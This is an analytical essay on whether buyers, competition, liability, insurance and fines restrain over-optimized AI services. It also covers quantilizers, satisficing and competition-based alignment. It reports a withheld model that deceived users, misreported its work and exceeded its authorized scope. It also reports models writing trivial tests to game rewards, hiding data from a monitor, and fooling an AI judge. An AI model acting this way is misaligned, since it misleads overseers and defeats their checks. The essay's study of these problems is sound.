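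Many buyers who already had enough performance used the savings from falling prices to buy better models, whereas Christensen's account implies they would have kept the money. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid per token stayed about the same while the price of any given level of ability dropped. In the 2026 journal version of the study, which asator quotes in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, the median ability of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025. So buyers may not use the best models at any given time but still move to better ones as the frontier advances. A provider that didn't improve its models would gradually lose these customers, even if none of them ever wanted the best model available.

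It is less clear how strongly buyers respond to price. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, concludes that demand depends little on price, because models priced 10 per cent lower were used only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more. But this compares different models, and an expensive model may be popular because it is better. Demirer and colleagues instead compared companies that sell the same model, using daily changes in their prices. When a seller cut its price by 10 per cent, its use rose by slightly more than 10 per cent. That is a modest response when customers could get the same model elsewhere, and it suggests that speed and dependable access also matter.

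Switching between models was common across the market but rare within a typical firm. The most-used model usually kept its position for only a few months. In any given month, though, more than half of firms used a single model, and most of the others sent over 90 per cent of their requests to one. New versions of Anthropic's Sonnet mainly took customers from older versions of Sonnet. Many customers therefore get better results by upgrading with their existing provider, so the third step of the commercial argument, that customers move to the provider with better results, is only partly right.

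More recent figures show a large shift toward cheaper models. Taboga estimated weekly use on OpenRouter and the share that went to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Closed models of the four companies (trillion tokens) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

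Nearly all of the decline in share came in the first half of 2026, when the four companies' own traffic almost tripled. Some customers left. Taboga mentions Lindy, a startup that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. But the share fell mostly because new use went largely to other models.

Token share is also a poor measure of revenue share. In mid-2025, according to a study Taboga cites, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open ones $0.23. At those prices, the four companies' 23 per cent of tokens would have brought in about 70 per cent of the revenue. This is only a rough indication, because actual prices in July 2026 were different and OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who can switch models easily. But it suggests a provider can lose most of the volume to cheap, adequate models and still find it profitable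 to compete for the demanding customers who remain.

### Speed and the ChatGPT router

Consumers weigh speed differently from the businesses that let their agents work for minutes. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it gave ChatGPT a router, a program that decides which model should answer each question. The router sent some questions to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that many users disliked the router from the start.

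OpenAI withdrew the GPT-5 router for many users four months later. Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025) dates the change to a release note of 11 December. Free users and subscribers to Go, the cheapest plan, would get GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected the reasoning model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* describes Instant as the fastest and cheapest model in its series.

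According to *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), the model router raised free users' use of reasoning models from less than 1 per cent to 7 per cent but reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users. Free users preferred a quick answer to a better one. Subscribers who paid $20 or $200 a month kept the router. This fits OpenRouter's evidence that demand for ability varies widely between customers.

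OpenAI's choice of faster default models is weaker evidence that users prefer speed than it first appears. Croma's *ChatGPT Free and Go tiers now use the fastest models by default* quotes OpenAI as saying it wanted to "maximise choice". OpenAI also had a financial motive, because reasoning models use more computing power and free users pay nothing for it. Speed, choice and savings could each have motivated the change, and the published reports don't show how much each mattered. Still, OpenAI would hardly have given hundreds of millions of people a weaker model by default if customers always chose the highest-quality answer.

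### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a stronger product meant to handle complex tasks with less human help. It had planned to release the model in October in ChatGPT and its coding service Codex. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the task the user had authorized without asking first.

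A business would care about these faults. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed restrict their agents to prevent unexpected actions, and a false report of completed work misleads the person who is supposed to check it. But the same model had also improved in a way customers would welcome. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it was less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was still difficult to make a model push through obstacles and also stay within its permitted scope. Customers want both, so it isn't clear how they would have judged the model.

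OpenAI said it held the model back because of its own policy. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and for telling users what it had done. No regulator ordered the decision, and there are no reports that customers, who had not yet had the chance to use the model, asked for it.

That bar may have depended on outside pressure. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* notes that a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. Florida's attorney general had also asked a court to stop OpenAI from releasing new models without outside safety checks. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face only two months earlier. Before that attack, the company had released GPT-5.6 Sol despite the model's known cheating. The two models' faults were not identical, but the contrast suggests that another incident would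 by then have hurt OpenAI more, in court and in Congress as well as with customers.

OpenAI had competitive reasons to release the model, since Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5 on the day of the announcement and OpenAI's annual developer conference was about to begin. The most likely explanation for withholding it is therefore an internal standard that recent incidents and the threat of legal action had made harder to relax. The decision shows that a leading provider can withhold a more capable service when competition is close, but it is poor evidence that buyers would have made it do so. OpenAI has not abandoned the model and plans to train it further for later versions of GPT-6.

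## Do those preferences weaken optimization or redirect it?

Buyers who value reliability, low cost and predictability do restrain AI services, but restraint can take several forms, and a service can be restrained in one respect and extreme in another. It may search less, comparing fewer candidate answers for each request. It may have less autonomy, doing less between human checks. Or its goal may stop short of the maximum, like "find a timetable without clashes" instead of "find the best timetable".

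| Service | Search per request | Autonomy | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a charity's fundraising letters | One draft | A person approves every letter | The largest possible donations |
| Plans a route for an oversized lorry | Millions of routes | A dispatcher approves the route | Any legal route |
| Files a firm's old documents | Very little | Works unattended all night | Every document in some folder |

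The letter-writing service can be strongly optimized even though it writes only one draft and waits for approval. Suppose its developer spent months training it to predict which of 50 million past letters brought in the most money. That training shapes every draft, and someone who approves letters one at a time may not notice that they all exaggerate the need. Many of the businesses that Pan and colleagues studied similarly limited an agent to a few steps but gave it the best model they could get.

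### Low cost

Cost limits search most directly, because a provider pays for search with every request but pays for training only once. Suppose a provider can get the same improvement either by generating four answers to each request instead of one, which adds 0.3 cents per request, or by spending $600,000 on more training. Training is cheaper if the provider serves more than 200 million requests. A provider with many customers will therefore search less and train more. Drexler's bounds on a service's time and resources restrict only the search, so they don't limit the optimization that the provider shifts to training.

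Providers can even do the searching in advance, during training. Khalaf and colleagues mention several methods that train a model to imitate the winners of best-of-n selection. The resulting model writes an answer that resembles the best of many but takes only the compute needed to generate one. If the score was faulty, the model also learns the faults, and customers can no longer avoid them by asking for fewer candidates.

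Shortening a model's reasoning can itself take careful training. *The Halt Vector* (2026) describes attempts to make a reasoning model stop once it has the answer. Rewarding good outcomes shortened only the longest stretches of reasoning. Training on examples that stopped at the right point had no effect, because the stopping decision made up 0.34 per cent of the text the model was trained to reproduce. Methods that forced the model to stop earlier applied the same cut to every problem and reduced accuracy.

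Cost does favor stopping early when further training makes the product worse. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for cloud platforms that rent out computers for training. The platform stops a run when its score on an independent quality test has fallen twice in a row, keeps the best version so far, and gives the machines to another customer. In a simulation, the rule cut wasted computing by 22 per cent, caught 99 per cent of the over-optimizing runs, and wrongly stopped 1.5 per cent of the healthy ones.

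Because the researchers built the simulation so that 60 per cent of runs trained against a reward model would over-optimize, it can't show how much a real platform would save. It does show that the amount of computing saved is a poor guide on its own. Stopping every reward-model run halfway saved far more computing, but wrongly ended about 65 per cent of the healthy runs.

### Reliability

A buyer who asks for reliability gives providers another score to raise. They may raise it honestly, for instance by training the service to cope with rare cases and broken tools, but they can also game it. Under the consistency metric of Rabanser and colleagues, a service that fails a task every time gets full marks for that task. Suppose a service always solves 70 tasks out of 100, always fails 10, and solves the other 20 in three attempts out of five. Its accuracy is 82 per cent and its consistency is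 0.81. If the provider makes it refuse those 20 tasks, accuracy falls to 70 per cent but consistency rises to 1. A buyer who looked at both numbers would notice the drop in accuracy.

Gaming is harder to notice when an AI model does the checking. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system that identified defects and explained its findings. An optimization process changed the system's instructions so that the system used vocabulary that its AI judge rated more highly. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, which would have made the service look much more dependable to anyone monitoring the pass rate, but its precision in identifying defects did not change.

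Several judges are harder to fool than one. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that combining reward models reduces reward hacking. But as Wahi points out, all the judges on a panel may reward long answers or familiar phrases, and repeated optimization can find a weakness they share. Better checks make optimization more likely to improve the service, but they don't reduce the amount of optimization.

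### Predictability

The preference for predictability comes closest to favoring weaker optimization, because the highest-scoring solutions are often unusual and hard for people to foresee or check. A delivery firm that wants to know where its vans will be may prefer slightly longer routes along familiar roads. Preferring familiar solutions can also improve results, as Yu and colleagues found when they penalized unusual answers.

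In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a training method that favors understandable plans. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards any sequence of actions that eventually succeeds, even if nobody can see why it works. Their method optimizes each step separately, and the reward for a step includes an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later. The model can still learn long plans, but training doesn't reward it for plans whose value the overseer can't see.

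In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. After ordinary training, it wrote tests that were trivial to pass, for example because they all had the same correct output. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA got a lower measured reward and did much better on the separate tests.

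Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend the method for today's systems because it gives up good strategies that an overseer can't foresee, and they think the present risks are too limited to justify that loss. Their example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled top players and turned out to be brilliant. A trading firm competing for rank would value such moves highly. The method also can't prevent bad behavior that earns a high reward in a single action, such as flattering the user.

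A service can also learn to look more predictable than it is. In another of these experiments, a model reviewed loan applications while a monitor checked its notes for references to the applicant's nationality, a factor in how well the loan performed. Under ordinary training, the model learned to record the nationality in a hidden form that the monitor missed. Some services are extreme but easy to predict, such as a video feed that always shows whatever will keep the user watching.

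### Stopping at good enough

In 1956 the economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" for searching only until an option is good enough. The program that stops at the first timetable without clashes is a satisficer. Simon used the idea to explain how people decide when they lack the information or computing ability to find the best option. As computing gets cheaper, a provider has less need to stop early for lack of computing power, so it would have to satisfice on purpose.

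*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies the idea to language models. The researchers scored answers for harmlessness on a scale from −36 to 0 and found that GPT-4 judged about 90 per cent of those above −12 to be harmless, so raising the score much further seemed unnecessary. Their method makes answers as helpful as possible while requiring their average harmlessness to reach a threshold and keeping the model close to its usual behavior. According to GPT-4, it beat the best earlier method on helpfulness by 22.3 per cent. A provider could easily want this design, but it satisfices only on the secondary goal, harmlessness, which leaves more room to optimize helpfulness.

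Capping the main goal still has risks. Many options may meet the target, and the cap doesn't prevent the service from choosing a harmful one. A service that tries to be as certain as possible of meeting the target may also take extreme measures. If a delivery firm has promised to deliver 95 per cent of parcels on time, its routing service might send twice as many vans as necessary.

### Choosing at random from the best ordinary actions

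Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different design called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the problem using the example of a system that must make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer would start from ordinary actions, such as those of human traders, rank them by score, and choose one at random from the top fraction q.

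The random choice limits harm that the score doesn't count. Suppose 1 ordinary action in 10,000 is disastrous and q is 1 per cent. The top 1 per cent of 10,000 actions contains 100 of them. In the worst case the disastrous action is among those 100, so the risk is 1 in 100. In general, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, which gives the bound

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of ordinary behavior.

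A full optimizer has no such limit, because it will choose the disastrous action every time if that action has the highest score.

The price is a lower score. If the scores of ordinary actions follow a normal distribution, the trade-off looks like this.

| q | Average score (standard deviations above ordinary) | Highest possible risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 1 in 1,000 |
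| 1% | 2.67 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 1 in 10 |
| 0.01% | 3.96 | No guarantee |

Choosing the best of a million ordinary actions would give an average score of about 4.9. Each tenfold cut in q adds less to the score than the one before but multiplies the possible risk by ten. *Embedded Agency* compares the setting to a knob that seems to improve performance while raising the risk, until the system fails, possibly without warning. A firm that sees the scores but not the risks will be tempted to keep lowering q.

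The bound assumes that hidden effects can be very bad but not very good. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that if hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only imitating ordinary behavior still carries a guarantee. Suppose loan officers occasionally ruin a customer and just as often save one from ruin, and the score counts neither. Their average hidden effect is zero, but a quantilizer might keep the decisions that ruin people and drop the ones that save them.

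Repetition weakens the protection too. In the example above, a service that takes 10,000 actions a day could cause 100 disasters a day, compared with one from ordinary behavior. The risk can grow even faster when harm depends on a combination of actions. With q at 1 per cent, two independent choices can make a harmful pair 10,000 times as likely.

A quantilizer also needs a trustworthy source of ordinary actions. For a service built on a language model, the obvious source is the model's own usual answers, which heavy training may already have distorted. Wahi gives an example with five possible answers and an initial average true reward of 0.31. When two rare, poor answers scored too high, best-of-n selection raised the true reward to 0.68, but it then fell toward 0.10 as selection continued to strengthen. A more restricted method still had a true reward of 0.60 at its limit. But when the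 most common answer was worthless and scored too high, the restricted method lowered the true reward to 0.04.

Quantilizers have done fairly well in simple tests. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues used a simulated grid with a few good squares worth 0.9 and one faulty square that displayed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing. A Q-learning agent spent almost all its time on the faulty square. A quantilizing agent collected about as much displayed reward and much more true reward, though its results varied more.

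Carey compared quantilizers with fully optimized agents in three simulated tasks, and the quantilizers earned more true reward in all three. In one task, a robot had to hop forward, but its score depended on how far it leaned. The optimized agent leaned until it fell over. A quantilizer with q at 1 per cent did substantially better than plain imitation of human players. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

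No company appears to have announced a commercial quantilizer, but best-of-n selection limits risk in a similar way. The service chooses among n of its usual answers, so the chance that it picks a harmful one is at most n times the usual chance, the same limit as for a quantilizer with q = 1/n. A provider that compares 16 answers therefore has a rough safeguard, perhaps without intending it, but the safeguard weakens as competition pushes n upward.

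### When a provider would choose moderation

A provider has a selfish reason to optimize less when that raises the value its customers can see. Khalaf and colleagues tested their softened version of best-of-n, which doesn't always pick the top-scoring answer, using trained reward models as proxies for the true reward. The right amount of softening kept the true reward at its peak when ordinary selection would have lowered it. When a proxy was always at odds with the true reward, the best setting was no optimization.

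The method for finding the right setting requires a one-time sample of true rewards, or a good substitute such as a more expensive judge. A customer-support provider might get one from records of which customers came back with the same problem. The charity's letter-writing service has no similar record of whether donors felt misled.

Stopping training early can also produce a visibly better product. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes using a reward-hacking detector to choose when to stop training a 7-billion-parameter language model. GPT-4 rated the resulting responses better than those from full training with the same reward model, and better than those from training with a penalty for moving too far from the model's original behavior. But GPT-4's ratings are only another proxy, and the trained model was small and is now old.

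That penalty is probably the nearest thing to moderation in everyday commercial training. A comment on the forum post *explained simply quantilizers* notes that modern training on human preferences includes it. The penalty discourages large changes on average, but unlike a quantilizer it doesn't cap how much more likely a particular harmful answer can become. Providers also choose its strength, and those whose customers compare proxy scores may be tempted to weaken it. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* shows that the true reward falls further short of the ideal as the penalty shrinks and the proxy gets worse.

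Buyers can encourage moderation by paying for a pass instead of a high score. A commenter on another forum post, *when to use quantilization*, gave the example of teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test results. If only a pass mark counts, good teachers who care about real learning can ignore the test, while weak teachers still teach to it. Someone warned in reply that all the teachers might exploit the measure as much as they could. By the commenter's reasoning, an AI provider whose system is well above the accuracy a hospital requires has little need to game the hospital's test, but a provider whose system is just below it has a strong reason to.

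These incentives disappear when other people bear the harm. Suppose two firms run trading services as quantilizers with q at 0.1 per cent, and a disaster would be a market crash that mostly hurts other investors. If one firm raises q to 1 per cent, the highest risk it can impose on those investors falls by 90 per cent, but its own advantage over ordinary traders shrinks by about a fifth. Its rival keeps its full advantage and can take the trades the first firm loses.

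## Can competition or law make providers bear the cost of over-optimization?

When an over-optimized service harms its buyer, the provider may lose that customer if the buyer notices the harm and can find something better. The provider usually doesn't lose customers when the service harms outsiders, so competition can at best protect buyers, and outsiders have to rely on the law.

### When buyers can see quality

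Economists sort goods by when buyers can judge their quality. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, such as chairs, which people can judge before paying, from experience goods, such as tinned soup, which they can judge only after use. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality the buyer may never learn. For example, a driver may never find out whether the garage replaced parts that still worked.

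Most AI services have some qualities of each type.

| Service | Visible before purchase | Visible after use | Rarely visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Fluency of a sample page | Complaints from foreign readers | Small changes of meaning |
| Coding | Success on a trial task | Crashes | Security holes nobody has exploited yet |
| Ad conversion | Price | Recorded sales | Whether those customers would have bought anyway |
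| Reading medical scans | Accuracy on a test set | A missed tumor that later causes symptoms | Unnecessary treatment |

Providers win customers mainly with the qualities in the left-hand column. If sacrificing the qualities in the right-hand column can improve these, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model predicts that strong optimization will sacrifice them.

When a quality appears only after use, the effect of competition depends largely on how soon customers notice a loss. Suppose an honest service earns its provider $20 a month from each customer for three years, or $720 in total. An over-optimized version scores better and earns $25 a month until the customer finds out that it is worse and leaves. The honest version earns more only if customers find out within about 29 months. ChatGPT's users noticed its flattery within days, but a security hole can stay hidden for years, and extra competitors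 don't help if nobody ever discovers the loss.

### Providers with different faults

A buyer may also find that every provider has goals that conflict with the buyer's own. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, show that the buyer can still do well if the providers' faults are different enough. Their main condition, market alignment, requires that some mixture of the providers' interests comes close to the user's:

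user's value ≈ w₁ × provider 1's value + … + wₖ × provider k's value + a constant.

The weights w can't be negative and must add up to 1. The largest error in this approximation, over all actions and circumstances, is ε.

In one example, a doctor consults AI models sponsored by drug companies. Each model favors better treatments but also favors its sponsor's drug. Suppose a patient would gain 8 points of health from drug A and 5 from drug B, and each provider values a prescription for its own drug at 4 extra points.

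| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's benefit | 8 | 5 |
| Value to provider A | 12 | 5 |
| Value to provider B | 8 | 9 |
| Average of the two providers | 10 | 7 |

The average exceeds the patient's benefit by 2 for both drugs, so adding a constant of −2 makes the match exact and ε is zero. The providers' biases cancel out even though neither provider is trustworthy.

In the version of the model closest to an ordinary purchase, each provider commits to a fixed way of answering, much as a company does when it releases an AI system. The user then evaluates all the providers and uses only the best one. Collina and colleagues prove that in any Nash equilibrium, where no provider can gain by changing only its own policy, the user does at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned provider.

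If the user were more than 2ε worse off than with a perfectly aligned provider, any provider could switch to the aligned provider's policy, and the user would choose it. In equilibrium no provider wants to switch, so each must value the present outcome at least as highly as the aligned one. Any weighted average of their values must therefore be at least as high under the present outcome. One such average is within ε of the user's value, so the user can be at most 2ε worse off, which contradicts the assumption.

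The drug example works the same way. Suppose half of the patients do better on provider A's drug and half on provider B's, by the same margin. If A recommends its own drug to everyone, patients gain 6.5 points on average. B can offer honest advice, which raises the average gain to 8 points. The doctor will prefer the honest advice, and so will B, because half of the patients now get its drug.

Other versions let the user consult every provider before acting, but they require further conditions. One theorem assumes that a perfectly aligned provider could teach the user the best action. Another requires only approximate learning, but the user must report her beliefs honestly and choose with some randomness. It also assumes that the user's knowledge and the providers' knowledge partly overlap, so that each is less useful to someone who already has the other.

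### How well the condition holds

To test market alignment, Collina and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini judge 1,000 moral scenarios and treated its answers as the user's values. They reworded its instructions in 100 ways to create 100 imperfect providers. The best mixture of providers had about 52 per cent less error than the best single one. When they used people's average film ratings as the user's values, the reduction was 71 to 75 per cent, depending on the method. A simple average of the providers did worse on the films than the best single provider, so weighting them equally did not cancel out their biases.

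These providers were mostly rewordings of one prompt for one model, so they resemble honest attempts that went wrong in different ways, and commercial bias may be less varied. Another test used real survey answers and opinions generated by nine language models, and again a mixture usually matched individual people better than any single model. None of these experiments involved firms with money at stake.

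Collina and colleagues also computed equilibria for small invented markets with up to six providers, and for one based on film ratings. The user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and in most cases adding a second provider helped the user significantly. These results support the theorem, but the simulated providers knew their own interests exactly, and the user could work out how good each policy was.

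The condition can fail when providers share an incentive. Suppose a short answer is worth 9 points to a user and an hour of conversation is worth 6, but advertising income makes the conversation worth 11 to every provider. Every mixture of the providers' preferences then ranks the conversation first. The theorem no longer rules out a market in which all of them offer it, and adding another provider with the same business model would not change this. Coding services that compete on the same benchmark have a similar problem, since they all gain from high scores on its faulty tests.

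The model is more pessimistic than a real market in one way, because its providers care what the user does but gain nothing from being chosen. A real provider might offer the short answer just to win the customer. The model is more optimistic in another way, because it assumes users know how well they would do with each provider. That assumption is reasonable for qualities people can see before purchase, but not for credence goods. Competition in the model also protects only the user, so if the doctor in the example were a fraudster, it would lead providers to give excellent help with fraud.

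### When useful work becomes scarce

Competition might also restrain a service through prices, even if buyers can't tell good work from bad. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) studies this with a model of a whole economy. In the model, firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which may divert some of it to an unauthorized task, such as passing evaluations without delivering working software. The owners know the agents' goals but can't directly control how they use the capacity.

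An agent with capacity A chooses an amount b to divert, leaving A − b for useful work. It maximizes

m(X) × Π(A − b) + f(b).

Here Π is the firm's profit from useful work and f(b) is the proxy score. X is the total that all agents divert, which raises the risk of a loss across the whole economy, and m(X) is the share of profit that firms can expect to keep after allowing for that risk. In the main version f(b) = ψ log(1 + b/b₀), so each extra unit of diverted capacity raises the score by less than the one before. An agent that diverts anything stops where

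m(X) × Πₐ = ψ/(b₀ + b).

Πₐ is the extra profit from one more unit of useful work. The left side is therefore the income the firm can expect to lose if the agent diverts another unit, and the right side is what that unit adds to the proxy score. A larger ψ means the agent gives the score more weight, and b₀ sets how quickly the reward for diversion shrinks.

Prices restrain diversion by making useful AI work more profitable (raising Πₐ). When all agents divert more, firms have less useful AI work to combine with human labor, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labor raises the profit on each remaining unit, which gives agents a reason to return to useful work. With the values Pinter uses in one illustration, halving the amount of useful work makes one more unit of it about 74 per cent more valuable.

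Shared risk makes it harder for competition or law to make providers bear the cost of over-optimization. Diversion by one firm's agents can damage other firms, as the attack on Hugging Face did, and a widespread loss would destroy income without reducing the agents' proxy scores. As total diversion rises, m(X) falls and useful work becomes less attractive compared with the score. Agents that expect little diversion therefore divert little, because useful work remains attractive, but they may divert a lot if they expect a lot of diversion.

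The illustration has two stable equilibria. The figures below follow from its parameters.

| | Low diversion | High diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity diverted | 3% | 87% |
| Chance of a common loss | 14% | 99% |
| Profit from one more unit of useful work, before any loss | 0.20 | 1.02 |
| The same profit, allowing for the expected loss | 0.18 | 0.02 |

In the high-diversion equilibrium, useful work is five times as valuable as in the low-diversion one, but firms expect to keep only about 2 per cent of the profit. A third equilibrium, with 35 per cent diverted, is unstable because small errors in agents' expectations would grow. In this deliberately extreme example, a common loss destroys 99 per cent of output.

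Pinter also asked AI models for plausible parameter values for 10,000 imaginary software firms, and obtained twelve assessments attributed to Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models. The central values in each assessment produced a single equilibrium, with 1.0 to 6.6 per cent of capacity diverted and a yearly chance of a common loss between 0.1 and 1.3 per cent. These figures are not measurements. The low diversion came largely from the models' guesses, and Pinter could not verify which versions had answered. Two of the 36 scenarios the models supplied implied that the probability of a common loss was much higher, at about 68 and 83 per cent.

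The price mechanism also works only if the agent takes its firm's profit into account. Pinter suggests that it might, because revenue pays for its computing. But developers often train a coding service only to pass tests, and a change in wages or prices would not affect how such a service behaves. Its owner would have to notice the lost profit and change the training.

The model covers diversion of AI capacity, not optimization strength. An ad-ranking service can put all its capacity into the task its owner chose and still mislead viewers. A scarcity of useful work would not restrain it, because the owner counts misleading viewers as useful work when it is profitable. The model also shows why firms may neglect a shared risk. Each investor in AI capacity ignores its effect on that risk, so in the one-sector version human welfare can rise if investors make a small coordinated cut in capacity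 or move some money from capacity to verification, such as hidden tests. More verification alone may not raise welfare, because it raises wages and so makes useful AI work less profitable.

### What product liability covers

Liability protects outsiders only if the provider expects to pay enough to make the harm unprofitable. In the earlier delivery example, each shortcut through a quiet street earned the firm $1 and did $3 of harm to residents. Suppose $2 of that harm is noise and $1 is the risk of injury. If the law compensates only injuries, and half of the injured people succeed in claiming, the firm expects to pay 50 cents per shortcut and still makes a profit of 50 cents.

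The largest recent change in liability is the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which treats software as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats AI providers as manufacturers. It excludes services as such, but it still covers a translation system that customers use over the internet, because that system is software. It applies to both narrow AI services and large general models. According to a European Parliament summary, the directive, numbered 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

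Liability under the directive is strict, so an injured person doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. According to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), the claimant must prove a defect and show that it caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts will also consider a product's ability to keep learning after release.

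Several rules suit services that change constantly. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) explains that a manufacturer can't escape liability by arguing that a defect arose after the sale if its own software update caused it. Courts can order a defendant to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if it refuses. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that German courts can also order the defendant to compile documents from existing information, and can extend the order to suppliers. This might give a court access to a developer's training metrics and safety tests, but it might also tempt a developer to avoid tests whose results could embarrass it.

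The directive still leaves large gaps. It compensates people for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but it gives companies no claim and doesn't cover data or property that people use only for work. Pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not by themselves trigger liability. This excludes most of the harm from the services examined above. Investors who pay wider spreads and viewers who buy fraudulent courses suffer only economic loss, and a company with a broken program can't claim at all. The provider of a companion chatbot that makes someone clinically depressed is more exposed, though courts may have to decide whether the fault lay in the software or in the information it gave, because information is not a product under the directive.

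In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot after her son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about the app's design to proceed, but distinguished them from claims about the ideas it expressed. The parties later agreed to settle, so the case produced no final ruling.

Other laws can cover what the directive leaves out, but they usually require fault. Hadfield and Koh point out that few legal systems hold people liable for actions they could not foresee or prevent, and that even strict liability tends to develop exceptions for such cases. An over-optimized system often reaches a high score in a way nobody anticipated, so its provider could fairly claim that it did not foresee the particular exploit. That claim would be harder to defend after a decade of published research on the general problem.

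The rules are still changing. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that European lawmakers are divided over reviving such rules. Italy has acted on its own with a decree, in force since 30 September 2026, that lets courts presume an AI system caused a claimant's harm unless the defendant shows otherwise, according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that, five days before the deadline for implementing the directive, Ireland had not published a draft law to do so. In Britain, Legal 500 reports, the Law Commission has proposed strict liability for software but will not make its final recommendations until late 2027.

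### Insurance

Liability gives a small provider little reason to be careful if it can't pay the damages. A firm with $5 million facing a 1 per cent chance of a $50 million claim expects to lose at most $50,000, while its victims expect to lose $500,000. Insurance can close this gap by charging the firm in advance.

This works only if the insurer can tell a dangerous service from a safe one. Suppose a safer version would cut the chance of the claim to 0.2 per cent. Ignoring the insurer's costs, the fair premium would fall from $500,000 to $100,000, so moderation would save the provider $400,000 a year. An insurer that can't distinguish the two versions might charge $300,000 for either, and moderation would then save the provider nothing. The insurer faces the same problem as the buyer of a credence good. If it relies on a standard test, the provider can optimize the service for that test's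 score too.

Some insurers have chosen not to cover the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies starting in January 2026. An exclusion leaves the cost with the provider. This gives the provider more reason to be careful if it can pay, but leaves victims less protected if it can't.

Specialized insurance has also appeared. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies through Lloyd's of London that cover claims by people harmed by an underperforming AI tool. The insurer judges underperformance against how the tool performed when the policy began. Such a policy might not cover harm from a service that was over-optimized from the start, because its measured performance may not have declined.

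Mondaq reports that Italy's new decree lets people harmed by an AI system sue the provider's liability insurer directly. This gives insurers a stronger reason to investigate, but it doesn't mean that every provider must have such insurance.

### Fines

Fines are better suited than lawsuits to small, widespread harms, because a regulator can impose them even when each victim has lost too little to sue. The EU's AI Act sorts systems mainly by use, so many of its rules apply to narrow services. Prohibited practices include manipulative or deceptive AI and the exploitation of vulnerable people, according to Mondaq. High-risk systems, which include many used in education, employment and essential services, must meet requirements for risk management and human oversight. A service that marks exams is therefore likely to be high-risk, while one that draws up timetables probably isn't.

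Lawmakers have postponed most of the duties for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The list of high-risk uses doesn't include ordinary ad ranking, trade execution or coding in any case. The ban on manipulation could apply to an advertising service, but only if the service distorts people's behavior in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

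Article 99 of the AI Act caps fines for large companies at €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for prohibited practices, and at €15 million or 3 per cent, whichever is higher, for most other breaches. A provider with a turnover of €1 billion that earns an extra €20 million a year by breaking a rule for high-risk systems would therefore face a maximum fine of €30 million. That fine deters the provider only if the chance of being caught and fined in full exceeds two in three.

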